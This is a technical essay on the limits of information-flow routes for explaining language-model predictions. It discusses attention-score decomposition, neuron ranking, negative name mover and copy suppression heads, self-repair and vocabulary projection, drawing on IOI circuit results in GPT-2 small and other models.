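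The retrieval task suits IFR because the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Heads that do so add a large vector from the right sentence, so a contribution's size is a good guide to its importance. IFR can find that sentence without using the answer. In the setting with two values for one key, AttnLRP, which does use the answer, recovered 25.4% of the source tokens, less than half as many as IFR.

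The benchmark's IOI task requires the model to compare two names that are both in the prompt, so the important components are the ones that favour "Mary" over "John". Their contributions may be a small part of the final vector, in which case IFR can easily rank other components higher. This fits the benchmark's IOI results. But IFR also works on arithmetic, where the model has to compute the answer, so it isn't limited to copying.

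Granularity also matters. IFR ranks tokens by adding up each token's contributions across all heads and layers, so errors in the scores of single heads can partly cancel, whereas the benchmark tests individual edges. A method could therefore be quite good at finding the relevant sentence but bad at showing which heads used it.

The masking results are harder to explain, since Jantsch and colleagues' prompts also have a single correct answer. The main reason may be the method of combining importances into a token ranking, as the earlier comparison with Chen and colleagues' masking test suggested. The type of masking can matter too. *ICE* (2026) found that changing the way tokens are removed or replaced could shift faithfulness results by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English tests that deleted tokens, the explanations did worse than a random baseline, so scores below random don't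 by themselves show that IFR has a special defect.

The retrieval results are the most relevant for finding which passage a model copied from, and they support using IFR's score. The benchmark is more relevant for finding the components that made a model choose one answer over another, and attribution patching is a much better choice for that task if counterfactual prompts are available.

None of these experiments tested a route as Ferrando and Voita defined it, extracted for a single prompt using a threshold. A direct test would keep the edges in a prompt's own route at their original values, give all other edges counterfactual values, and compare the result with that of doing the same for random connected graphs of the same size. *Matryoshka attribution* extends the benchmark to heads and neurons at individual tokens, so part of the software for this test already exists.

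## What a route leaves unexplained

Even a route that passed such a test would leave much of a prediction unexplained. In the IOI sentence, it might show that a head copied a vector from "Mary" to the last position, but not why the head attended to "Mary", what the vector contained, or whether the model would still have answered "Mary" without that head. The usual defence is that a route only has to narrow the search to a few components, which users can then examine. Examining them helps much more with some of these questions than with others.

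### Why a head attended where it did

IFR treats attention weights as constants, but in IOI those weights contain much of the solution. The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, so the answer depends on what directs their attention. Wang and colleagues found that four S-inhibition heads direct it, where S stands for the repeated subject, "John". These heads attend from the last position to the second "John". Their output at the last position changes the name movers' queries, the vectors that a head compares with earlier positions. When Wang and colleagues patched this connection using three-name sentences, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

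An IFR route may well include the S-inhibition heads, because they write to the last position, which the search follows down through every layer. However, the search scores these heads by how much of the vector they supplied, and the route doesn't link them to the name movers' attention. A head that steers attention with a short vector could fall below the threshold even if the answer depends on that head.

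The attention scores can be split up as well. Before the softmax function turns them into weights, each score is the dot product of a query from position $i$ and a key from position $j$. The residual streams at both positions are sums. If their parts are $c_a$ and $c'_b$, with normalisation fixed, the score is a sum over all pairs:

$$s_{i,j}=\sum_a\sum_b\frac{(c_aW_Q)\cdot(c'_bW_K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

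Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices, and $d$ is the length of its query vector. Suppose the query at the last position has one part that matches any name and another, from the S-inhibition heads, that avoids "John":

| Part of the query | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Matches any name | 3 | 3 |
| Avoids "John" | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 3 | 1 |

If these were the only two positions, the head would put 88% of its attention on "Mary". Without the second part, it would split its attention equally.

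*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used sparse autoencoders to split both residual streams into features, so each term in the sum is a pair of features that people can read. Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs had also held attention fixed, which made them useless for many prompts. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph showed only a path from "Sally" to the answer "Sally". The new method showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of selected heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

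Another of their examples would be even harder to understand from a route. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. In both cases, information moves from "banana" to the colour word, but one set of heads carries it when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". IFR's sub-edges could show that different heads were involved, but not that the heads were comparing the two words.

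The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, because each weight also depends on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find cases where a position received little attention because something inhibited attention to it. They also need a trained autoencoder for every layer, and errors in these autoencoders can hide the next step. In a multiple-choice question, for example, they couldn't fully trace what had activated the features for "correct answer".

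Chen and colleagues split the scores by component instead, which requires no training. On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, they ranked the heads that influenced the name movers' queries, excluding those in the first layer. S-inhibition heads appeared every time, with a median rank of 1. For the name movers' keys, they appeared in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. This matches what Wang and colleagues found by patching, but Chen and colleagues computed their scores without a counterfactual. An IFR user could apply the same split to the heads in a route. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for small, readable subspaces in which queries and keys match.

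This gap probably matters more when texts are long than when models are large, because each head can attend to more positions in a long text. A model with more heads has more scores, but users only have to split the scores of the heads they want to explain.

### Inside the feed-forward block

Even the best-known circuit, the one for IOI in GPT-2 small, doesn't explain what the FFNs do. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they removed any single FFN except the first, but not when they removed all the later ones together. They left the FFNs' role to future work.

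The LM Transparency Tool fills part of this gap by listing the neurons that contributed most. In an example from Tufanov and colleagues, neurons in layer 5 of OPT-125m suppress the most recent input token. A user who saw only the FFN in the route wouldn't know this.

The list shows what the neurons wrote, but not why they were active. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its input weights with the normalised residual stream. This dot product is another sum with one part per earlier component, so Chen and colleagues also trace why a neuron was active by dividing its credit among those parts.

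It is less clear whether neurons are good units for an explanation. Many seem to respond to several unrelated concepts, which is one reason researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Li and Subramani's results are more favourable to neurons, since their neuron circuits were far more specific to a task than circuits of heads and whole FFNs. Autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, but they need extra training.

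The important neurons also changed from prompt to prompt. Similarly, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that a small set of neurons did most of the erasing of what earlier components wrote on any one prompt, but that the set varied between prompts. This variation makes it harder to give a neuron a description that holds across prompts, though it isn't a serious problem for IFR, which explains one prediction at a time.

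The gap grows with model size. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 FFN neurons and Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000. A route can narrow down the token positions to inspect, but FFNs usually pass the threshold, so the user may still have to rank the neurons of nearly every layer at those positions.

### Heads that push an answer down

Two heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the negative name movers, attend to names like the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Patching them increases the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John".

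IFR gives zero to a term whose removal would lengthen the sum, so a route can leave out a head that opposed the answer. It can also include such a head without showing that it opposed the answer. Suppose a head adds $(-1, 2)$ to a sum that ends up as $(4, 3)$. The head lowered the first coordinate, which might represent "Mary". But removing its term would leave $(5, 1)$, with length 6 instead of 7, so its proximity is 1. The route could then include the head as if it had supported both coordinates.

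In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the correct word, "war". This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on GPT-2 small's predictions. A route without the head would leave out part of the reason the model predicts "war" rather than "love". McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods won't give faithful explanations if they find only the components that support an answer.

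Suppression seems to be common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a study by Oskin of 18 models, in which the total logit contribution against the predicted token was a median of seven times the contribution in favour. The model can still predict that token, because it only has to score higher than the others. Some of the opposing contribution may also have lowered every logit by a similar amount, which wouldn't affect the choice.

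Newer models also seem to differ from GPT-2 here. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models often partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of such neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the second layer was responding to the first. They found this pattern in models of different sizes but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

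A cosine similarity of −0.2 wouldn't usually reduce a layer's importance to zero, because most of its output still points in other directions. The bigger risk is that a route keeps an edge whose contribution the next layer erases. Suppose the residual vector is $(4, 0)$, a head adds $(0, 2)$ from "Mary", and the next FFN adds $(0, -2)$. This returns the vector to $(4, 0)$, with nothing left from "Mary". IFR gives the FFN an importance of 0, then traces back to $(4, 2)$, where it gives the "Mary" edge 0.33. The route therefore includes "Mary" but leaves out the FFN that erased its contribution. Keeping the edge would be right only if another component had used the information before it was erased.

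This gap seems to depend more on model family than on size. It also makes it harder to generalise from Ferrando and Voita's tests of routes against known circuits, since those circuits came from GPT-2 small.

Direct logit attribution can fill part of the gap, because its scores keep their sign. It works best for heads that suppress an answer directly, and McDougall and colleagues found that most of head 7's effect was direct. Users could also label heads once per model and attach the labels to any route. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) produced such labels for GPT-2 small, correctly identifying its three name movers as copying names and its two negative name movers as suppressing them.

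### Backups and self-repair

A route describes a run in which every component was working, so it is a poor guide to removing a behaviour from a model. Other components may take over when those on the route are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in IOI, eight backup heads had the largest direct effects. Only four of these had closely resembled name movers beforehand. Of the other four, two had copied both names, one had copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. A route may include some of these heads because of what they normally write, but it can't show that they would take over.

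Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When the layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from another attention layer taking over. The rest came from late FFNs that normally lower the leading token's logit, and lowered it less once the attention output promoting that token was replaced.

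Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead and tested several model families and sizes on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in the later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the normalisation scale changes from $S$ to $S'$, and nothing else responds, the answer's logit changes by

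$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. IFR can't predict this because it holds the normalisation fixed.

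Suppression heads also contribute to self-repair. When the name movers are removed, the negative name movers have less to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues found that this explains 39% of the self-repair in IOI. A route that drops the negative name movers would therefore also mislead readers about the effect of removing the name movers.

Self-repair probably isn't limited to small models, though there is no good evidence that it gets steadily stronger with model size. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3% to 10% of the heads to change an answer. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't altering, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads had been compensating.

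*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair to find the backups. It removes a primary circuit and looks for components that had little effect before but matter after the removal. IFR users could similarly disable the heads in a route, extract a second route from the altered run, and compare the two. This takes one more forward pass, but it would miss backups that still write too little to pass the threshold.

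### What the vectors contained

A route shows where information came from, but not what the information was. To help users interpret it, the LM Transparency Tool offers vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. This method multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix, as the model does in its last step, and lists the tokens that the vector would promote or suppress. Users can apply it to any node in the route or to the output of a block, head or neuron.

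Projection works well for heads that copy or suppress words. Wang and colleagues simulated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name, and found that name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time. For the average head, the rate was less than 20%. In 78% of cases where the copy suppression head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

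Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary is much less useful when the vector is used by another head. The S-inhibition heads pass the name movers both the name to avoid and the position where it first appeared, and the position matters more. Wang and colleagues traced this position signal to earlier heads. Altering the signal in those heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8%. No word in the vocabulary means "the name at the fourth token", so projection is unlikely to reveal such a signal. Researchers can find it by patching, or by looking for the directions that heads use to communicate, as *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) does for IOI.

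Projection can also identify content that never reaches the output. McGrath and colleagues measured the effect of each layer in Chinchilla in two ways, by projection and by replacing the layer's output. The two measurements were poorly correlated except in the late layers, partly because later FFNs erased some of what earlier layers had written. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers write several interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones. They didn't test that explanation directly, but the reversals they measured are a good reason to project the next few nodes as well and check that the token is still there.

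These results suggest that projection describes the end of a route better than its middle. It is unclear whether projection works less well in larger models, because the model family and the layer both affect how well it works.

### Whether a route can safely narrow the search

Tufanov and colleagues point out that large models can have thousands of heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons, many of which do something recognisable only on certain inputs. It makes sense to inspect these components on predictions where they were active, and a route provides a list of candidates after one forward pass. Some routes contain many more components than others, though, so how much work this saves varies.

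The table shows whether each follow-up can recover a component that the route dropped.

| Question | Follow-up | Can it recover dropped components? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did a head attend there? | Split its attention score by earlier component | Yes, if they wrote to either position |
| What did an FFN do? | Rank its neurons | No, but routes rarely drop FFNs |
| What opposed the answer? | Direct logit attribution | Yes, if run on every component |
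| What would take over? | Disable the kept heads and trace again | Yes, if backups then write enough |
| What did a vector contain? | Vocabulary projection | No |

Keeping too many components mostly wastes time. Chen and colleagues found that first-layer components got high credit both on IOI prompts and on prompts with three different names. Their credit seems to work like a constant bias. Heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name was repeated. Comparing the two sets of prompts therefore helps remove generic components, but it requires a suitable second prompt, which they didn't have for the greater-than task.

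Leaving out a component that matters is worse, because a user who trusts the route won't look for it. In *MIB*, IFR's circuits for the IOI task were worse than random, which suggests that this is a real risk, although that test didn't use single-prompt routes.

Narrowing is probably safe enough for finding the passage a model copied from, but it is much riskier for explaining why the model favored one answer over another. For such explanations, users should at least run direct logit attribution on every component and add those with large effects in either direction to the route. Splitting the attention scores of the kept heads can then recover other heads that used short vectors to influence where those heads attended.

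These checks would still miss a head that writes a short vector, has little direct effect on the answer, and influences another head that the route also dropped. Finding such a head would require searching the whole model, for example with attribution patching.
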